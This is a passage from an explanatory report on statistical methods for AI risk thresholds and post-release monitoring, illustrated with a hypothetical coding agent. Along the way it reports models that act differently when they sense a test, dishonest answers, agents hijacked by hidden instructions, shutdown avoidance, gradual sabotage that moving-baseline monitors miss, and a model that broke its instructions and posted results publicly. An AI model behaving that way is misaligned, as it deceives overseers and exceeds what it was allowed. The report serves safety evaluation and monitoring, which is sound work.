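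The coding agent's company could use the same method before testing its next version. It could ask both security specialists and experienced forecasters for the probability of a major breach if the agent passes a given hacking test, and again if a particular safeguard is in place. Agreement among them would be useful but not decisive, because people who have read the same evidence can make the same mistake.

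### Safety margins and early-warning tests

Forecasts of when models will gain dangerous abilities are uncertain enough that a company also needs early-warning tests, which check for a level of ability below the dangerous one. A company worried about an agent breaking into a well-defended network might test it on a small practice network with known flaws. If the agent consistently fails there, it is unlikely to break into a well-defended network. If it succeeds, the company has time to prepare.

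The trend can help set the warning level. The safeguard takes four months to build. If horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow by a factor of 2.2 in that time, so the warning level should be 160 ÷ 2.2, or about 74 hours. But the company accepts only a 10% chance of being late, so it should use the faster doubling time of about 2.5 months. Horizons then grow by a factor of 3.1, and the warning level falls to about 52 hours.

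This still assumes that somebody notices the warning immediately. If the company tests every three months, an agent could pass the warning level the day after a test, so the company needs to allow for seven months of growth. That lowers the warning level to about 22 hours, which models have already passed. On these assumptions, the company should start building the safeguard now or test much more often.

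Models also improve in jumps. Cotra notes that Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours and that Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12. Another 2.4-fold increase could take an agent from just below a 74-hour warning level to beyond 160 hours in a single release. The margin has to be larger than the biggest jump the company considers plausible, or one release may cross both the warning level and the dangerous level. It also has to allow for users who get more out of the model than the company's testers did.

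Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once included a numerical safety buffer. Under the 2023 version, tests were supposed to trigger a warning while a model was still a factor of six in scale away from dangerous ability. The company measured scale mainly by effective compute. If effective compute grows ninefold in a year, as in the earlier example, the buffer lasts almost ten months. If the rate of progress doubles, it lasts less than five months, even though the developer most needs the time when progress is fast.

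The buffer proved hard to establish. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that it had not designed its tests in one area to show that the buffer existed. It wrote that its techniques "aren't capable of giving confident buffer predictions", so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. It considered the risk minimal because abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but acknowledged that it might later need quantitative predictions. Some of its tests had also left out basic ways of getting better answers from a model, such as choosing the best of several attempts.

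A developer can easily promise a sixfold safety margin, but keeping that promise requires knowing where danger starts and how capability grows on the way there. Anthropic, which had one of the most detailed policies in the industry, admitted that it could not do this with confidence. A company with fewer resources should be wary of any margin it can't connect to test results.

Anthropic does not seem to have adopted another fixed multiple. It responded in 2024 by noting the problem in its new policy. It also extended the time between rounds of tests from three months to six, though this was because it felt the shorter interval led to rushed work. When it released Claude Opus 4.5, it tried a different kind of margin by promising to write a report on sabotage risks for every future frontier model clearly more capable than that one, whether or not the model had crossed the AI research threshold.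 This requires comparing a new model with an old one, which is much easier than measuring how close the new model is to being dangerous.

Since February 2026, the main substitute has been the Risk Report, in which Anthropic assesses its models together. This lets the company consider evidence that a single multiple would leave out, such as the quality of its safeguards, but it doesn't guarantee any particular safety margin. Up to six months can also pass between reports. Horizons grew by about 80% in six months when they were doubling every seven months, and they more than triple in that time at the November pace.

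## Turning test results into a decision

A company that has set a limit and run a test still needs a rule for deciding whether the model passes. Passing every model that scores within the limit is too lenient, because a test covers only a small sample of what users will ask, and a model can do well by luck.

### A measured rate below the limit

xAI, the maker of the Grok models and now part of SpaceX, used to have limits that illustrate the problem. In its framework of December 2025, xAI (2025) still made deployment conditional on an answer rate below one in 20 for restricted questions and a dishonesty rate below one in two on MASK, which tests whether models contradict their own beliefs when they are under pressure to lie. Neither number appears in the version that took effect on 30 June 2026. In it, xAI (2026) refers to acceptance criteria without stating them, adds a "margin of security"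 of unspecified size, and bases the final decision partly on overall judgment.

Suppose a model answers six of 200 restricted questions, a measured rate of 3%. This isn't strong evidence that its true rate is below 5%, because a model with a true rate of exactly 5% would answer six or fewer by chance about 12% of the time.

Statisticians deal with this by calculating an upper bound. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the true rate p at which a result this good or better would occur only 5% of the time:

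> sum over k = 0 to 6 of C(200, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(200 − k) = 5%

Here C(200, k) is the number of ways to choose k questions out of 200. The solution is about 5.8%. Since this is above 5%, the test hasn't shown that the model meets the limit. If the model answered 12 of 400 questions, the measured rate would still be 3%, but the upper bound would fall to 4.8% and the model would pass. With 200 questions, it can answer at most four and still pass.

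A percentage is hard to use without a sample size. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* gives a refusal rate of 96.7% for dangerous chemistry requests, so the model failed to refuse 3.3%, but it doesn't give the number of requests. If the model failed to refuse two of 60 requests, the upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 10%. If it failed to refuse 20 of 600, the bound is 4.8%.

xAI's limit on dishonesty had a similar problem. Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning* lists the model's MASK dishonesty rate as 47% with reasoning on and 63% with it off. The 47% result would show that the true rate was below 50% only if the test had at least about 750 questions. The limit also didn't specify whether reasoning should be on or off.

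Another model exceeded the limit by far more than sampling error could explain. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reports that this coding model was dishonest on 71.9% of questions. xAI released it anyway, arguing that few people would use it as a general assistant. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critical post, objects that the limit made no exception for coding models. A company may have good reason to think a test is irrelevant to a product, but it should write down the exception before it sees the score.

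### When a test finds no failures

The calculation is simpler if nothing goes wrong. If each trial independently has a probability p of failure, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. The upper bound is the value of p that makes this 5%:

> (1 − p)^n = 0.05
>
> n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
>
> p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. After 100 clean trials, for example, the upper bound is about 3%.

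| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 59 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 |

A perfect score can therefore mean little. The *Grok 4.6 Model Card* from SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) reports that the model refused 100% of dangerous requests in two internal biology and chemistry suites, but it doesn't give the number of requests. If a suite had 59 requests, a perfect score would rule out a failure rate of one in 20, but with 30 it would rule out only about one in ten.

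The rule also shows why the coding agent's company can't test for a major breach directly. To keep the chance of a breach below 2% over a million sessions, the rate must be below two per 100 million sessions. Ruling out a higher rate would take about 150 million clean test sessions, or 150 times as many as the agent will run in the 90 days. Ruling out more than four unauthorised actions per 10,000 sessions takes only about 7,500 clean sessions. It is therefore more practical to test an indicator, such as unauthorised actions, and use a risk model to estimate the chance of a breach from it.

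### Adding what the company already believes

A 95% upper bound is calculated by a method whose bounds are at least as high as the true rate in 95% or more of tests. This does not mean that the true rate has a 95% probability of being below a particular bound. A trigger based on "the probability that the rate is above 5%" needs a Bayesian calculation, which combines the test result with a prior (what the company believed about the rate before the test).

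For a failure rate, the usual choice is a Beta prior. Beta(a, b) works roughly as if the company had already seen a failures and b successes. If a test then finds k failures in n trials, the updated belief is:

> Beta(a + k, b + n − k), with an average of (a + k) ÷ (a + b + n)

Beta(1, 1) treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. A company whose earlier models answered about 1% of restricted questions might use Beta(1, 99), and a sceptic who expects 10% might use Beta(10, 90). All three can apply their priors to the same result of six answers in 200:

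| Prior | Average rate after the test | Probability that the true rate is above 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1), no expectation | 3.5% | 12% |
| Beta(1, 99), expects 1% | 2.3% | 0.7% |
| Beta(10, 90), expects 10% | 5.3% | 57% |

Suppose an extra safeguard costs $1 million and would avoid a $20 million loss if the rate is above the 5% limit. The cost-loss rule is to add the safeguard when the probability of exceeding that limit is above 5% ($1 million divided by $20 million). The test result therefore justifies the safeguard under two of the priors, but not under the one the company would probably prefer. The company should commit to a prior before the test and also report the result under a sceptical one.

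The prior matters even more for rare failures. After 1,000 clean trials, someone who started with Beta(1, 1) expects a failure rate of about one in 1,000. Someone who started with Beta(1, 9,999) expected one in 10,000 before the trials and expects one in 11,000 after them, so nearly all of the apparent safety comes from the starting assumption. Results from an earlier model are a reasonable basis for a prior, but a company should give them less weight than new results because the new model may behave differently.

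### The rule-out standard and its false alarms

Under the rule-out standard, a developer treats the limit as crossed unless the upper bound is below it. OpenAI has applied this standard in some cases without stating a confidence level. The opposite policy is to wait for proof, treating the limit as crossed only when a lower bound is above it.

With 200 questions, a 5% limit and 95% confidence, both policies treat a model as below the limit if it gives four or fewer answers that count toward it, and as above the limit if it gives 16 or more. Between five and 15, the test is inconclusive and the policies differ. The rule-out standard requires safeguards that may be unnecessary, while a company waiting for proof releases the model without safeguards even though it may be above the limit.

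The standard prevents misses well but can produce many false alarms. The table gives the probability that a model passes under each of three rules.

| True answer rate | Measured rate below 5%, 200 questions | Upper bound below 5%, 200 questions | Upper bound below 5%, 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | over 99% | 95% | over 99% |
| 2% | 99% | 63% | over 99% |
| 3% | 92% | 28% | 94% |
| 6% | 23% | 0.6% | 0.1% |

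A model with a true rate of 3% is within the limit, yet it fails the 200-question rule-out test 72% of the time. Suppose a company tests 100 models, 90 with a true rate of 2% and ten with a true rate of 6%. If it looks only at the measured rate, it can expect about one false alarm and two misses. Under the rule-out standard, it can expect about 33 false alarms and almost no misses. The rule-out standard is worth using if a miss is more than about 14 times as bad as a false alarm, which is plausible for help with biological weapons but less so for rude answers.

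A longer test is often the better solution. With 1,000 questions, a model can fail up to 38 and still pass the test, and the rule-out standard produces hardly any false alarms for models with a 2% failure rate. The main exception is a model whose failure rate is very close to the limit, because even a huge test may not show which side of the limit it is on. Developers also have to set the number of questions in advance, because if they keep retesting until a model passes, they no longer have 95% confidence in the result.

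### Forecasting rare behaviour

The zero-failure rule uses only whether each trial failed. A model may refuse a dangerous request 999 times and comply the next time, so a single refusal doesn't show how likely the model was to comply. Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, measured this probability in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) and used it to forecast what would happen when a model received many more queries.

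They call the chance that a given query produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability. Most queries have a tiny one, and much of the danger comes from the few with the highest. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds, which is roughly the highest value to expect among n queries. Jones and colleagues draw on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, to argue that Q(n) should follow a power law:

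> −ln Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

The forecaster finds the constants C and k by fitting a straight line, on logarithmic scales, to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test. The forecaster then extends the line to the number of queries expected after release.

Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk in size by a third, from −6 to −4. Under the power law, it shrinks by a third of its current size each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

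| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability to expect |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 |

A tester who sent each of the 1,000 queries once would almost certainly see no failures. But after a million queries, users would probably have found one that causes a failure about once in every 15 attempts.

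The same curve gives the chance that at least one query in a whole deployment produces the behaviour, which is the figure a trigger would usually need. If the elicitation probabilities are p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, this aggregate risk is:

> 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

It can be high even when no single query is very dangerous.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. For each substance, they had a language model write 100,000 queries. They made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 queries and compared the forecasts with the results for much larger sets. The main experiments used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both models.

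Of the forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value for the worst query. Across all the misuse settings, some of which used only 100 test queries, the figure was 72%. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Forecasts of aggregate risk from 1,000 queries were typically wrong by a factor of about 20, compared with roughly 300 for the simpler method.

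An error of that size limits which decisions can rest on the forecast. If the method put the coding agent's 90-day risk at 0.5%, a factor of 20 either way would give a range from 0.025% to 10%. The estimate would justify a review, but the range is too wide to be a basis for deciding whether to pause.

Most of the experiments also measured only the probability of one particular harmful sentence or of a revealing keyword, which is narrower than real harm. The researchers could calculate this probability directly from the model. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, they took at least 100 answers to each query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted how many contained the keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would produce the keyword more than half the time. This approach requires many answers per query, and 100 are too few to estimate a probability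 of one in a million.

Jones and colleagues also forecast whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown under any of 100,000 sets of instructions. Their forecasts of the highest probability of such a choice were off by only five percentage points on average, but the questions were multiple choice, and a model may act differently when it has real tools.

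The method assumes that queries after release resemble those in the test, which is a strong assumption about attackers because they change their approach when one fails. The fit also depends on only ten data points and has no uncertainty estimate. A company that uses the method should repeat the forecast on several separate samples of queries and treat wide disagreement among the results as a reason not to rely on the forecast.

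### What a larger sample can't fix

All of these calculations describe the model as the company tested it. Weak elicitation, meaning too little effort to draw out the model's full ability, can make a dangerous model look incapable. An agent that breaks into a practice network on 2% of attempts has a 30% chance of failing 59 times in a row, but an attacker who uses it for 100 independent attempts has an 87% chance of getting in at least once. Better tools or instructions might also raise the 2% rate. If the company thinks outsiders could make the agent five times as successful, its own tests should rule out a success rate of 1% rather than 5%, which takes 299 trials without a success rather than 59. Multiplying the rate this way doesn't help if testers have missed a technique that turns complete failure into regular success.

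Tests of ability should measure the model at its strongest. SpaceXAI ran most of Grok 4.6's tests of dangerous knowledge without production safeguards, and measured refusals separately. For Grok Code Fast 1, xAI tested dangerous abilities with the tools a coding agent would have, but ran the dishonesty test without them.

A test can also provide less evidence than its number of questions suggests. If 200 questions are really 20 questions with ten wordings each, and the model treats every wording alike, a perfect score rules out only failure rates above about 14%, rather than above 1.5%. xAI translates its general refusal questions into several languages, and a model's answers to a question and its translation are unlikely to be fully independent. Graders also make mistakes. If the grading program catches only 80% of failures, ruling out a true failure rate of 5% takes 74 clean results instead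 of 59.

Changing how a test is scored can make a limit meaningless. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) gives a dishonesty rate of 27% on a version of MASK. The figure for Grok 4.5 was 0.67%, but by then xAI had stopped counting answers as lies when the model was obviously playing a role. Nobody can tell from these two numbers how much more honest the newer model is. A limit should specify the test version and scoring rules, and the company should set it again if either changes.

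The test may also differ from real use. Grok 4.20 complied with almost none of the harmful requests in xAI's chat test, which had several thousand prompts. When the same model worked as an agent, it complied with 30% of explicitly malicious tasks, and 33% of attempts to hijack it with hidden instructions succeeded. The company with the coding agent would learn much more from the agent results, even if the chat test were ten times as large.

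Grok 4.6 shows a similar gap. It refused every dangerous request in xAI's two suites, but xAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026) reports that it refused only 59.2% of the disguised tasks in an outside test by LatchBio. The 46 tasks looked like ordinary research, with the hazard hidden in places such as data or mislabelled files. Grok 4.6 still did better than every other model LatchBio tested, and *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026) reports SpaceX's claim that Grok 4.7 has since set a record on LatchBio's tests. A failure rate of about 41% on disguised requests is consistent with a rate near zero on open ones, but a company worried about determined attackers should base its trigger on the rate for disguised requests.

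Even a precise, realistic test may measure the wrong thing. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argues that MASK "has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment". If so, the company could measure a dishonesty rate of 1% with a tight upper bound and still learn little about whether it could lose control of the model.

Finally, a model may recognise that it is in a test and behave differently, as xAI acknowledged in its 2025 framework. Suppose a model answers six of 200 restricted questions, but recognised half of the questions as tests and refused all of those. Its rate on the other 100 is 6%, twice the measured rate and above the limit. In xAI's audit, Grok 4.20 mentioned in 9% of cases that it might be in a test, and xAI noted that this "does not rule out unverbalized awareness". More questions of the same kind would only make the company more certain about how the model behaves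 in tests.

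## Monitoring after release

Once customers are using the coding agent, the company can count what goes wrong in real sessions and update its forecast every Monday, though each look at the data adds another chance of a false alarm.

Suppose the company tests each week's sessions with a 5% false-alarm rate. If the agent stays safe all year and the weeks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

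> 1 − 0.95^52 ≈ 93%

The company can expect two or three false alarms a year. If each week it retests all the data collected since release, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is lower, because successive tests share most of their data, but it is still several times 5%. The upper bounds that the company calculated before release also hold only for one test of a size fixed in advance.

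A stricter weekly test, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, would keep the chance of a false alarm over a year to about 5%. However, one week of data contains little evidence about rare events, and this test ignores data from earlier weeks. Sequential methods combine evidence over time and account for repeated testing.

### Wald's sequential test

The statistician Abraham Wald published the sequential probability ratio test in 1945, and factories used it for quality control. After each piece of data, the tester accepts one of two hypotheses or keeps collecting data.

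Suppose the company counts only serious unauthorised actions, which are those that expose a customer's passwords. These are much rarer than the few per 10,000 sessions recorded when harmless lapses are also counted. The company considers the agent safe at 2 serious actions per million sessions and unsafe at 6. If one in 200 of these actions leads to a major breach, the chance of a breach over the agent's million sessions in 90 days is 1% at the safe rate and 3% at the unsafe rate, which is above the 2.5% pause level.

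The strict weekly test would be slow to detect an unsafe agent here. It would fire only after three serious actions in one week, which an unsafe agent would produce about once every 83 weeks.

Wald's test compares how well the two rates explain the data so far. After t million sessions with k serious actions, the ratio is:

> ratio = (6 ÷ 2)^k × e^(−(6 − 2) × t) = 3^k × e^(−4t)

Each serious action triples the ratio, and sessions without one gradually shrink it. The company chooses a 1% false-alarm rate and a 10% miss rate, which set the two limits:

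> fire the trigger: ratio of at least (1 − 10%) ÷ 1% = 90
>
> accept that the agent is safe: ratio of at most 10% ÷ (1 − 1%) ≈ 0.10

If there have been eight serious actions after the first million sessions, the ratio is 3⁸ × e^(−4), or about 120, so the trigger fires. If there have been seven, the ratio is about 40, so the company continues monitoring.

| Sessions so far | Serious actions that fire the trigger | Serious actions that clear the agent |
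|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 6 or more | Too early to clear |
| 1 million | 8 or more | 1 or none |
| 2 million | 12 or more | 5 or fewer |
| 4 million | 19 or more | 12 or fewer |

The company can check this table every day without raising the false-alarm rate. If the agent is safe, the ratio behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1, plays a fair game and can't borrow. That gambler has at most a one in 90 chance of ever reaching $90, however long the game lasts.

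Wald's test also takes roughly half as many sessions on average as a fixed-length test with the same error rates, which would need about three million. *AgentAssay* (2026) uses Wald's test to check whether an AI agent has got worse after a change. In an example where the agent should pass 90% of its trials, a fixed-length test takes about 109 trials, while Wald's takes about 52 on average if the agent has not got worse.

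An alarm with a 1% false-alarm rate can have well below a 99% chance of being right, because that chance also depends on how likely the company thought it was beforehand that the agent was unsafe. If the company started at 10%, a likelihood ratio of 120 raises the chance that the agent is unsafe to 93% and the breach forecast to 2.9%, which justifies a pause. If it started at 1%, the same ratio raises the chance to only 55% and the forecast to 2.1%, which calls for a review.

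### Detecting a change

Wald's test assumes that the agent has been either safe or unsafe since release. An agent can also become unsafe later, for example after a model update or when attackers discover a new trick. If the company kept adding to the same ratio, a long safe period would delay detection of the change. If the rate jumped to 6 serious actions per million after two safe years and eight million sessions, the trigger would take nearly two more years to fire.

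The cumulative-sum chart, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, solves this by never letting the total fall below zero. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), which uses the chart to find the point where a model's reasoning becomes confident, gives the rule as:

> new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + new evidence)

The evidence is the logarithm of the ratio for the latest data. For the coding agent, each serious action adds ln 3, or about 1.10, and each week of about 78,000 sessions subtracts 0.31. The company could fire the trigger when the total reaches 4.5, the logarithm of 90.

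At the safe rate, this chart gives a false alarm less than once in ten years on average. It detects a jump to 6 per million after about 1.5 million sessions, or four and a half months. That is a long time to leave customers exposed, but serious actions are too rare for the chart to be much faster. It would detect a jump to 20 per million in under a month.

The company can detect an increase sooner by also charting a more common event. If unauthorised actions of every kind tripled from 4 to 12 per 10,000 sessions, a daily chart would signal the increase in about two days, even with a higher limit to keep false alarms just as rare. However, harmless lapses can increase without any change in the dangerous ones, so this alarm is a weaker reason to pause.

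The chart also depends on the unsafe rate that the company chose. With rates of 2 and 6, the total tends to rise only if the true rate is above about 3.6 per million. At 3 per million, the agent is 50% more dangerous than the company assumed, but the total tends to fall back towards zero and would take years on average to reach the limit by chance. *Many Steps into One* (2026), which uses the chart to decide when an AI agent should stop reusing a memory, cites earlier work showing that a chart built on wrong assumptions can take longer to detect a real change than to give a false alarm. The company should therefore set the unsafe rate at the smallest increase it wants to catch.

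*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) instead tracks a model's average risk since monitoring began. This average is easy to explain to managers, but it responds slowly to recent changes. If the coding agent's rate tripled after eight million sessions, its average would rise only from 2 to about 2.4 per million over the next million sessions.

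In *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, Xie (2026) argues that operators should monitor language models for changes because users, tools and the models themselves keep changing. Operators could track the rate of refusals, errors or human corrections. In Xie's account, an alarm might lead to an audit, human review or the suspension of one feature.

### Ranges that stay valid

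A company may want to know how high the rate is, not just whether it has crossed the threshold. An ordinary 95% confidence interval is reliable only if the company decides in advance when to calculate it. A 95% confidence sequence is a series of intervals, updated as data arrive, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses one so that a tester can stop as soon as the estimate is precise enough.

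A company can build a confidence sequence by running a sequential test for each possible rate at once and keeping the rates that have not been rejected. Each test compares its rate with a weighted mixture of rates that the company chooses beforehand. For a 95% sequence, a test rejects its rate if the likelihood ratio against it ever reaches 20.

If the company uses an exponential distribution with an average of 4 per million as the mixture, the range after eight serious actions in a million sessions is about 2.2 to 19.6 per million. The ordinary interval is narrower, at 3.5 to 15.8, but it assumes the company looked at the data only once.

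The range excludes the safe rate of 2 but includes 5, which corresponds to the 2.5% pause level. The company therefore has good evidence that the agent is worse than it should be, but can't yet conclude that the risk is high enough for a pause. It would still pause under a rule-out standard.

### When the counts are wrong

All of these methods assume that the company's counts are right, but some incidents come to light only weeks later. Suppose eight serious actions occur in the first million sessions, but investigators have confirmed only four by the day of the check. The ratio is then about 1.5, far below the threshold of 90. If the company usually confirms half of its cases by this point, it should also halve the number it expects under each hypothesis. The ratio becomes 3⁴ × e^(−2), or about 11. This is fairer, but the trigger still doesn't fire because the four unconfirmed cases are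 missing from the count.

Vaccine regulators have the same problem. In *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea*, Jeong, Cho and colleagues (2026) adjusted for delay in this way when they analysed past records of more than 43 million vaccinated people month by month. Their tests would have flagged heart inflammation and severe allergic reactions before the Korean authorities acted on either. They found no signal for a bowel condition that nobody suspected the vaccines of causing. These results are encouraging, although the researchers used hindsight to choose the conditions.

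Some reports also turn out to be wrong. If one of the eight serious actions proves to have been authorised, the ratio falls from 120 to 40 and the trigger should not have fired. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* (Silva and Maro, 2026) gives an example in which a test that fires on four events has a false-alarm rate of 1.2%. If one event later drops out, the company has in effect acted on three, which raises the false-alarm rate to 11%. Silva and Maro propose deciding beforehand how many events might drop out and raising the limit to allow for them. For the coding agent, allowing for one mistake means waiting for a ninth serious action, which takes about 15 more days at the unsafe rate.

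Confirming a breach can take even longer, perhaps six months, and until then the company has to rely on indirect signs. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) simulated delays of 30 to 180 days with data on about 590,000 card transactions. The indirect signs always revealed a change in the kind of transactions coming in, but they missed changes in which transactions were fraudulent when the transactions themselves looked the same. The experiment used one dataset and artificial changes, but the reason for the failure is general. If attackers learn to make their requests look like ordinary coding tasks, a chart of request types will show nothing unusual.

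Missed events can nearly disable a trigger. If the company detects only half of the serious actions, an unsafe agent will appear to have 3 serious actions per million instead of 6, and the cumulative-sum chart will keep falling back towards zero. The company can estimate how much it misses by planting staged incidents in its logs. If investigators find 50 of 100, the company should test for rates of 1 and 3 per million instead of 2 and 6. The chart will then work, but will take twice as long to catch an unsafe agent as it would if every event were detected.

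Better detection can look like a rise in danger. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems*, a history of an American monitoring programme, describes an early trial in which, contrary to earlier studies, an older vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough seemed to cause fewer seizures than its replacement. Recorded seizure rates had risen over the years, most likely because clinics were collecting more data. The coding agent's company could guard against this by also tracking something unrelated to security, such as failed builds. If both counts jump in the same week, the logging has probably changed.

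A change in how customers use an agent can also raise its rate of serious actions. Suppose the agent takes 1 serious action per million sessions when it writes code and 6 per million when it administers servers. If the share of server work rises from 20% to 60%, the overall rate doubles from 2 to 4 per million, even though the agent behaves the same in each kind of work. A trigger meant to detect a worse agent should therefore adjust for the mix of work, but a trigger on the probability of a breach should use the unadjusted rate, because the customers' risk has doubled.

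One common response is to compare the agent with its own recent past. *WATCH* (2025) proposes a monitor that adapts to mild changes in use and raises an alarm at severe or harmful ones. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) found a serious weakness in moving baselines, which can miss gradual sabotage. In simulated groups of AI agents that learned from each other, a fixed baseline repeatedly raised alarms about ordinary learning. A baseline that moved with the previous 200 steps avoided these alarms and caught an agent that turned to sabotage over ten steps. However, it mostly missed one that did so over 800 steps, even though that agent did more lasting damage.

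Helm and colleagues conjecture that every monitor faces this trade-off. If the coding agent's rate grows by 5% a month, it more than triples in two years, yet each month is only about 10% above the average of the previous three. The company should use a moving baseline to notice sudden changes and also keep a fixed limit, derived from its risk tolerance, that does not shift when the rate changes gradually.

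### Flags on single sessions

A monitor can also try to stop a single bad run before it finishes. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) adapts Wald's idea to do this. A separate model scores each step an agent takes, and the test divides the likelihood of those scores in a failing run by their likelihood in a successful one. In theory, flagging a run when this ratio reaches 20 keeps the false-alarm rate to 5%.

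In practice nobody knows the exact ratio, so Sadhuka and colleagues estimate it from a few hundred past runs and use separate runs to set the limit. Across six datasets and three agents, their test found more failures than simpler rules and controlled false alarms better. Under the zero-failure rule, setting the limit requires at least 59 successful runs for 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 5%.

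In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) compared a sequential test with a simple rule that flags a conversation or solution as soon as one score falls below a fixed level. The simple rule was competitive and raised alarms earlier, though the sequential test caught more failures in some settings.

The quality of the scores mattered more than the choice of test. The monitors caught nearly all harmful outputs when they used a scoring model trained for the exact task, but less than 80% when they used a general-purpose one on another dataset. When Schirmer and colleagues replaced a specialised scorer with the model's own confidence in its words, detection fell from over 90% to about 50% at a false-alarm rate of 30%. A company with a limited budget should probably improve the scores first.

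Those false-alarm rates would be far too high for the coding agent. At 5%, a monitor would flag 50,000 of its million sessions. Even a much better monitor produces mostly false alarms when bad sessions are rare. Suppose one session in 100,000 is bad, meaning that somebody ought to stop it, and the monitor flags 90% of bad sessions and 0.1% of good ones. Over a million sessions:

| | Sessions | Flagged |
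|---|---|---|
| Bad | 10 | 9 |
| Good | 999,990 | about 1,000 |

Only nine of about 1,009 flags, or 0.9%, are real. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.01% would raise that share to about 8%. Adding a second, independent check that confirms 90% of the real flags and 1% of the false ones would raise it from 0.9% to about 45%. But two programs are unlikely to be fully independent, because both may flag the same unusual but harmless sessions.

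Pausing the whole agent after every flag would mean 11 pauses a day at $40 million each. Ignoring the flags would also be a mistake. With a 1% chance of a $2 billion breach, the expected loss over the million sessions is $20 million, or $2 million for each of the ten bad ones if they account for all the risk. A flag with a 0.9% chance of being real therefore represents an expected loss of about $18,000, which easily justifies interrupting one session while somebody reads it but is far too little to justify shutting down the agent.

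A flag should therefore pause the session and start a review. If the reviewer confirms a serious action, it counts toward the sequential test. If that test fires, the company reviews the whole agent and pauses it if the updated forecast is above 2.5%. One confirmed case can still justify pausing the agent immediately if it reveals a weakness that attackers could use against every customer.

Vaccine monitoring works similarly. *Safety of Ancestral Monovalent BNT162b2, mRNA-1273, and NVX-CoV2373 COVID-19 Vaccines*, an American study of children, calls its monthly sequential tests "a rapid screening method" because comparing rates in vaccinated children with past rates does little to rule out other explanations.

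The company also has to check whether reviewers can keep up. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) suggests measuring the severe actions a monitor misses, the burden of false alarms, the time to detect and contain a problem, and the share of unsafe actions stopped before they affect anything outside the system. The last measure matters most for password theft, because a review that ends an hour after the theft does not undo it.

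### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a case of this kind of monitoring. The company had trained a model to work alone for very long periods and gave some of its staff access. The model often kept trying where earlier ones had given up, and it sometimes broke its instructions to finish a task. In one case, it posted its results on a public website despite instructions to share them only inside the company. OpenAI's tests before deployment had not captured such behaviour, so the company paused access to the model.

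OpenAI doesn't mention any forecast or numerical limit behind this decision. A sequential test might not have helped at first, because it counts only events that somebody has already defined. *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* notes that drug regulators likewise use such tests mainly to watch for harms they already suspect. To find new kinds of failure, people have to read what the system did.

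The model's individual steps could look acceptable even when the whole sequence was not, so OpenAI built a monitor that reads everything the model has done so far in a session. It looks for signs that the model is getting around a user's limits or a safety boundary. If it finds any, it can pause the session and alert the user, who reviews the work and can let the model continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI also wrote new tests based on the incidents and trained the model to retain its instructions for longer.

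OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of earlier cases in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. The company then restored limited access. Several weeks later, it had seen no serious attempts to get around the safeguards and was tuning the system to interrupt people less often.

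OpenAI's replay of known failures is good evidence that the monitor works on the failures that led to it, but weaker evidence about new ones. OpenAI doesn't give the number of cases or the share the monitor caught. If there were 20 serious cases and the monitor caught them all, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14%. The replay also can't show how often the monitor will interrupt harmless work.

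OpenAI notes that replays also don't always reproduce the model's misbehaviour, because its choices are partly random and the reconstructed setting is imperfect. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, studied when a company can judge a new safeguard from old logs. A log shows everything up to the point where the safeguard would have ended the session, but it can't show what the agent would have done next if the safeguard had refused one step and let it try again.

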